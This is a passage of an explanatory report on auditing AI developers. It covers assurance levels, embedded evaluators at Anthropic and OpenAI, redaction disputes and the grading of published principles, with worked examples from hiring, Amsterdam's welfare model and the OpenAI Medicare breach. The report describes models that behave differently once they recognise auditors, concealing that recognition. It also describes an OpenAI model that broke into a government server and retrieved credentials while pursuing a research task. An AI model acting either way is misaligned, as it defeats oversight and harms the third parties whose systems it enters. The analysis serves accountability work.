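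Apollo was preparing to work inside AI companies when it published this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for Apollo, make a more detailed case. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a company correctly and then draws the wrong conclusion about the whole.

A company whose model passes an audit can still pose risks in four ways. It may have riskier models than the one the auditor saw, such as research versions or internal tools with wider permissions. It may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. Safe parts can combine into something unsafe, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of software that carries out long chains of actions. Finally, the company may protect the model's weights poorly, and anyone who steals them can run the model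 without the safeguards that the auditor tested. Thieves have already stolen AI research secrets from at least two leading developers.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. If a company cannot account for some of its computing power, it may have trained a model that the auditor doesn't know about. Auditors can better judge how far to trust the company's safety documents if they know who writes them and under what pressure.

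### Four kinds of risk

The proposal covers four kinds of risk. Brundage and colleagues compared these risks with the developers' policies and with the main rules as of January 2026.

| Risk | Example | Developers' policies | California and New York laws | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | A criminal uses a model for a cyberattack | Partly covered | Partly covered | Covered |
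| Unintended behaviour | A model permanently deletes critical files | Partly covered | Partly covered | Covered |
| Information security | A thief copies the weights or customers' data | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Harmful relationships between people and AI | A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot | Partly covered | Not covered | Partly covered |

The researchers checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every incident except those that did not cause very significant harm and those involving other kinds of AI, such as driverless cars. That is reassuring about familiar problems, but past incidents are a poor guide to unprecedented catastrophes. The list also leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, since an auditor could hardly trace these to one company's decisions.

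### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits vary in how long they take and how much the auditors trust the company, and readers need to know both. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe these differences.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditors take on trust | What they can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with its filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards |
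| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view of the models' workings, records of tests and decisions, and interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving them | Careless safety work, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice |
| AAL-3, high | Years; weights, training data, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs |
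| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

Suppose a company tells its auditors that it has trained no other model as capable as the one under audit. At AAL-1, the auditors would have to take the company's word. At AAL-2, they would look at records of how the company used its computing power and question staff in several departments, but a determined company could still hide a project from them. At AAL-3, they would have a full account of computing use and could spot a large gap. At AAL-4, they would also check the hardware that produced the account for tampering.

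Auditors at AAL-1 might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is useful, but longer testing might have found some evidence. At AAL-2, the auditors would also rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined was the one customers were using. Someone other than the company must pay for an AAL-3 audit.

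AAL-4 draws on arms control. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety. It could include rewards for whistleblowers who report hidden computing power, and tests that destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering.

In January 2026 the researchers thought only AAL-1 was achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways of protecting secrets. AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of highly capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

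Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. The levels are a sensible way to state how much an audit can prove, but nobody has yet tested whether AAL-2 audits catch problems that AAL-1 audits miss.

In 2025 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most capable models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. The researchers count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic gave METR unpublished internal documents, answered written questions and let it interview key employees.

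### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. So that outsiders could confirm the companies were slowing down, he proposed embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models.

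*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing these assessors to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not other companies followed. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to do likewise.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms

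On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject:

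- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
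- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the organisation's terms in detail. The table compares the main terms at the two companies.

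| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to an employee's, including internal tools | Selected models, records and staff; Transluce has to ask for anything more, and OpenAI decides |
| Scope | Risk assessments, and reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports | One agreed subject for each assessor, or two for METR |
| Payment | METR took none for its autumn assessment, but used Anthropic's models free of charge | Transluce takes none; OpenAI pays for its computing and provides devices and workspace |
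| Veto | Anthropic cannot block a report | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information |
| Delay | METR published its first assessment a week after finishing work on site | OpenAI can ask assessors to wait before publishing |
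| Right to publish | METR publishes its results and can reveal whether its findings relied on redacted material | Apollo and Transluce publish their own reports and can explain how OpenAI's limits affected them |

OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks OpenAI chose credible assessors and gave them valuable questions when nobody was forcing it to. He makes an exception for Goodfire, whose role looks to him much like contract work. The exception seems fair, since an assessor that helps debug a training run would later be judging its own work.

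The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction on Transluce, because harm from internal use is one of the main reasons for putting assessors inside a company. However, the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release, will get the full report, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to it. The committee is therefore a forum in Bovens's sense, though it belongs to the organisation being examined.

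A rule about interviews could matter almost as much. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects readers from office gossip, but it also makes it hard to publish evidence of a culture of cutting corners, because employees may describe such a culture but it is rarely documented.

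### What METR found at Anthropic

The first results came from METR's study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, starting before Anthropic announced the new access. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

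METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The estimate relied heavily on an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds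 in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than a silent redaction, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement.

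A second document shows more clearly what inside access can achieve. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk from AI doing AI research. METR read both the public version and a private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

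In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have found this difference, and a paid consultant might have kept quiet about it.

METR's review of the equivalent section of Anthropic's February 2026 report also prompted Anthropic to plan corrections to the report. METR published both its original review and an updated one, so readers could see what the review had changed.

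Redactions have not always been so extensive. In March 2026 METR reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic redacted five passages. METR thought that publishing them would have disadvantaged Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding. The autumn study covered the speed of Anthropic's research, which competitors would want to know, so some increase in redactions was to be expected.

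The audit behind these results fell between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The 11 weeks and the interviews resemble AAL-2, but METR relied largely on data that Anthropic supplied. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI look closer to AAL-1, and its report cannot appear before January 2027.

Evaluators can also assess a whole company without being embedded in it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of unpublished information. METR sent each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public details METR could disclose. This approach lets evaluators compare several companies at once, but they see less of each company's daily work than embedded evaluators do.

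### Cultural capture, redaction and the comparison with banks

Evaluators who share an office with the people they evaluate may come to share their views. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo expects auditors to get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

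Yet Chiodo also thinks that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Embedding assessors in a company provides that access. To limit friendships between assessors and staff while keeping it, the company could rotate assessors every few months and have someone who has never worked on site review their conclusions.

Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they used to. The researchers have an obvious grievance, so assessors would do well to ask current staff whether this is true.

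Chiodo thinks that a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei replies that Anthropic may remove only proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, and cannot remove a finding because it is unfavourable. OpenAI has made Apollo a similar promise. Edwards remains wary because she expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. The autumn assessment supports both sides, since METR published its conclusions freely but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence.

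Some redaction is unavoidable. A report that explained how to get past a model's safeguards would help criminals, and evaluators can have security problems too. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and probed its public systems, although it believed they reached nothing sensitive. But the company should not make the final decision on what to redact. A regulator or an agreed arbitrator could read the full text and decide which redactions are justified.

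The comparison with bank supervisors shows that outsiders can work inside a company for a long time and see its secrets without making them public. But it applies only partly, because a bank supervisor works for a public authority that can order the bank to change, and the bank cannot remove the supervisor. Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and too little independence. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

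METR is less dependent on Anthropic's money. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and it took no fee for the autumn study. But it needs Anthropic's permission to enter the building, which may influence an evaluator as much as a fee would. Gyges is therefore right that METR cannot check Anthropic as a regulator checks a bank. It can still publish findings that Anthropic would prefer to word differently, as it did in the August report.

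Finding enough experts for an audit may be harder than writing good terms for it. Chiodo wants an audit team to match the development team role for role, because only a specialist can judge another specialist's work. A team of six can't do that at a company with thousands of employees, so it has to choose a few questions and disclose what it has left out.

### Models that recognise who is asking

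Even a well-staffed team can get a misleading result if a model behaves differently with auditors than with everyone else. In August 2026 Transluce reported that leading models do this. Its researchers gave the models the same tasks but changed who seemed to be asking, and Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the models had adapted to the person.

The effects were small on average. With employees of AI companies, the models tended to give more cautious answers, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. Some older models mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer do so visibly, which removes the easiest way to detect this recognition. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Steinhardt said.

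A small average difference can still matter if the behaviour is rare and serious. Suppose a model hides its mistakes in 2% of tasks for ordinary users but in only 1% of tasks for users who appear to be safety researchers. An auditor who tested it only as a safety researcher would report half the rate for ordinary users. The auditor would need to run about 2,300 tasks under each identity to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

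This is awkward for embedded assessors, because a model may detect from the surrounding files and accounts that it is inside an AI company. They should repeat important tests under several identities, including ordinary customers, and report the results separately. Chiodo also wants auditors to sample a model's behavior when it does not expect to be observed. Steinhardt objects that sampling real conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor can reasonably use invented tasks to look for new dangers and real records to check whether the model behaves the same way outside the tests.

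### What the law requires

The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, and the White House accord that both companies signed is a pledge, not a legal duty.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the Act does not require them to hire any. Outside audits may be mandatory under the New York and Illinois laws, depending on their current text.

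The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, but they can do the testing themselves. The European Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. These evaluations cover only models, so they are much narrower than the audit of a whole company that Brundage and colleagues propose. OpenAI uses one document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the main requirements of both the California Act and the EU code.

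A legislature that wanted to require outside audits of AI developers could start from the Digital Services Act's rules for large platforms. It could then give the regulator the right to read the unredacted report and bar companies from removing their assessors without the regulator's consent.

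## Checking published principles against outcomes

More organisations are adopting responsible-AI policies, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but this work is not keeping pace with the spread of AI. A published principle costs little to write and proves little by itself. To find out whether an organisation lives up to one, a reader can work through four steps:

1. Rewrite the principle as a claim that could turn out to be false.
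2. Find the internal rule that puts the claim into practice.
3. Find evidence that staff followed the rule.
4. Find evidence of the result.

How far the reader gets determines the grade.

| Grade | What the reader has found |
|---|---|
| Stated | The principle and nothing else |
| Documented | A written rule, with someone responsible for it |
| Carried out | Records showing that staff followed the rule |
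| Verified in outcome | Measurements that support the claim, checked by someone who is not responsible for the result |

If the measurements show that the claim is false, the reader should mark it "contradicted" however good the paperwork is, because an organisation can follow all its rules and still get a bad result. It can also get a good result without a rule, but nobody can be confident that this will happen again. The reader should save a dated copy of the principle before starting, because organisations edit their websites.

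### Grading "our hiring tools treat people fairly"

Suppose the haulage company publishes this sentence. No test could contradict it, because the company can decide later what "fairly" means. The reader therefore has to split it into narrower claims and grade each one. With invented evidence, the results might be:

| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A rejected applicant can ask a person to look again | A sentence on the website | Stated |
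| Recruiters read a random 5% of the applications below the cut-off | A written instruction, but no log | Documented |
| At every depot, the tool advances women at no less than 90% of the men's rate | The analyst calculates the ratio every month, as the rules require, but a third of applicants did not state their sex | Carried out |
| A one-year career break lowers an applicant's rank by more than five places in a hundred in no more than 25 of 500 pairs | The outside auditor found 41 such pairs | Contradicted |

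The company should not average these into a single fairness grade, since good monthly calculations do not help an applicant who lost out because of a career break.

Outsiders can usually get only the first or second grade of evidence. They can read the principle and sometimes the rule, but the logs that would show whether recruiters followed it are confidential. A director can get the logs and still struggle to verify the outcome, because many applicants' details are missing, as in most of New York's bias audits, and nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done the job.

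The company could fill part of the second gap by picking 100 women and 100 men at random from below the cut-off and having assessors who do not know their scores interview them. If the assessors found 30 of the women suitable but only 15 of the men, the tool would probably be underrating women, since chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time. The conclusion would still depend on the assessors being fair.

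### Scorecards for AI companies

Several research groups have graded AI developers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they made to the US government. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. A panel of experts graded nine companies' safety practices for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026).

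| Scorecard | Main figures | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Average 53%; highest OpenAI, 83%; lowest Apple, 13% | Disclosure, with some evidence of process |
| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | Average 41 out of 100, after 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023 | Disclosure |
| Future of Life Institute | Anthropic C+; OpenAI and Google DeepMind C; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral F | A mixture of disclosure and process, with some attention to results |

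The White House obtained eight commitments from AI companies on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang and colleagues turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest in discussion with the team. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have kept a commitment and still received a zero.

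The companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect their models' weights from theft, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. Wang and colleagues give the average score as both 17% and 22.9%. The lower figure must be right, because none of the other five companies met more than two of the three requirements, which limits the average to 20.8%. Some companies may have good reason to disclose little, since a detailed account of their security measures would help thieves.

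One of the 30 questions was whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. To pass, the company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed, and OpenAI failed despite having the highest total score.

High scores need to be interpreted as carefully as low ones. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, largely because those with no models that generate sound or images got full marks. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. In the terms used above, most of the points were for claims that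 are documented, and a few were for claims that are carried out.

The transparency index does not measure outcomes either, so a company could score well by frankly describing a dangerous model. Scores also depend on effort, since companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers did considerably better. AI21 Labs rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. The average score fell, but this does not show that any particular company became more secretive, because researchers can add companies and revise the questions from year to year.

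The AI Safety Index is broader, with 37 indicators in six areas. Ten of the indicators concern information sharing, where the best grade was B+. The best grade for "existential safety", which is about preparing for AI that could threaten humanity, was D+. The "current harms" area comes closest to measuring results, but eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and another panel might give those risks less weight.

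A customer choosing between vendors can use all three scorecards to decide what to ask. But the haulage company could not learn from any of them whether a ranking tool built on one of these models would treat its applicants fairly.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

The city of Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications an investigator should examine. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. An investigator can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, so a mistaken investigation does harm even if the applicant eventually gets the money.

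In 2025 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports published an investigation of the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' account of the methods, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, is unusually detailed because the city provided code and documents on request and ran the journalists' tests on its own data.

The city had followed most of the standard advice. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and gave it 15 pieces of information about each applicant, not including sex or ethnicity. It brought in academics and consultants. It also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city promised in the Dutch government's algorithm register, on overheid.nl, to decide after a pilot whether the new method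 was better for residents.

The city had to choose a measure of fairness before anyone could check whether a model was fair. The figures for its first model show that the choice mattered a great deal.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
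| Share of those with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants whom it had flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

It first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be flagged wrongly, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. The developers then changed how much weight the model gave to different examples in its training data, and most of the gap disappeared.

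From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on every new application. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations went up instead of down, and investigators were barely more likely to find a problem than before. The city shelved the model in late November.

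The city's evaluation of Smart Check succeeded even though the software failed, because the city had chosen its measure in advance, collected results from real use and accepted the findings even though that meant giving up years of work. If the city had stopped after correcting the first model, it could have published a sincere, well-documented but false claim that the software was fair.

The success came late, however, and as a result some applicants faced investigations they should not have. The city could have tested the corrected model again on new applications before letting it affect anyone. It also let the model completely replace screening by caseworkers during the pilot, so it had nothing to compare the results with. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have provided a comparison.

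Welfare recipients had criticised the project itself, and no measure of bias could address that criticism. Dropping the model did not make the system fair, since the city's own figures suggested that caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men.

The evidence is limited because Lighthouse Reports worked from totals the city had calculated, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, which mostly matched unpublished internal reports.

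### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

A promise of openness is harder to check than a promise of fairness, because often only the company knows what there is to disclose. In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it in September. Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on what it had said it would disclose.

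In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025), OpenAI announced a policy "that we will follow" when it reports security flaws to other organisations. The September 2025 version, *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, deals with flaws in other people's software and sets no deadline for telling the owner. OpenAI reserves the right to depart from the policy, and says that the policy gives nobody any rights and that nobody should rely on it.

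After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) made a more direct promise. On 28 July it wrote, "We'll continue to notify service owners directly," referring to accounts on other services that its models had misused. This promise also had no deadline. The Medicare model had not used an account, so the promise's purpose fit that case better than its wording did. Any legal duty to report the breach is separate from this promise.

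OpenAI had asked the model to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and discovered a way to run commands on the server. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes at length from OpenAI's later statement, which lists internal files and credentials among the things the model had retrieved, but no individual patient records.

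Documents that a minister tabled in parliament in November show how the time was spent. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), except the date of the breach, which was 19 June in Australian time.

| Period | Approximate length | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | 55 days | OpenAI had yet to record the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI had recorded it but had not told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
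| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia had an email from OpenAI, but the prime minister's office did not know |

Only the middle period tests OpenAI's openness. The first reflects a failure of monitoring, because the company had not noticed the breach and so could not disclose it. The government was mostly responsible for the third, although OpenAI had sent its warning to an address for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), citing the Guardian, adds that Sam Altman met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September and, according to Marles, did not mention the breach. This does not establish that Altman knew about it.

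Judged only by its wording, the promise to notify owners earns the grade "carried out". OpenAI wrote to Services Australia and offered a briefing. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had also notified dozens of other organisations whose services its models had affected. But such a notice is meant to let the owner fix the vulnerability and look for damage, and Services Australia could do neither for almost three months.

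The first notice was also wrong on an important point. OpenAI reported in the email no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement later that month included credentials among the things accessed.

OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a full account once its investigation was complete, and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It had published preliminary findings on Hugging Face in July, but the victim had already detected and announced that attack, so OpenAI could not have kept quiet. That disclosure is therefore weaker evidence of openness than how the company acts when nobody else knows about an incident.

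If OpenAI had promised to tell the owner within three days of recording a breach, the promise would have been easy to check, and the company would have missed the deadline by nearly four weeks. Because it had made no such promise, it could be late without breaking its word. The consequences came only after the news was public. OpenAI apologised on 28 September, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, where the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Australia now plans to create an AI safety regulator and to require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). The new law will need a reporting deadline, and it should say whether the deadline runs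 from when the breach happens or from when the company discovers it.

### Ethics-washing

Ethics-washing means using published principles to look responsible without behaving any differently. It resembles audit-washing but doesn't require an audit. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create an illusion of significant action while a company changes nothing. Principles may also persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary.

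Companies can also withdraw a principle when following it might hurt them. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments about pausing development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Defenders of public principles reply that publishing them gives other people something to enforce. An employee who objects to a launch can quote the company's words to a manager. A regulator can compare conduct with the promise, as GAO did when it counted the unfinished tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan. The US Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's false claims about its practices as deception. Even the companies' retreat from their commitments on pausing was visible only because they had published them.

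Each side is right in some cases, depending largely on how the organisation words its principle. Amsterdam chose a measure of fairness that its model could fail, and acted when it did. OpenAI's disclosure policy has no deadline and disclaims any reliance, so a court would find little in it to enforce. A company can sincerely mean a policy like this, so a reader doesn't need to prove bad faith. A more useful test is whether the organisation has ever done something expensive or embarrassing because of the principle.

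Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit the kind of company making them, and allow the public to check them, for example through a report six months later on what each company has done. The haulage company could follow this advice by replacing its sentence about fairness with the four claims in the table, naming the person responsible for each, and publishing the results twice a year, including the failed career-break test. Its lawyer might well object because of the risk of lawsuits, which is probably one reason companies seldom write their principles this way unless a law requires it.
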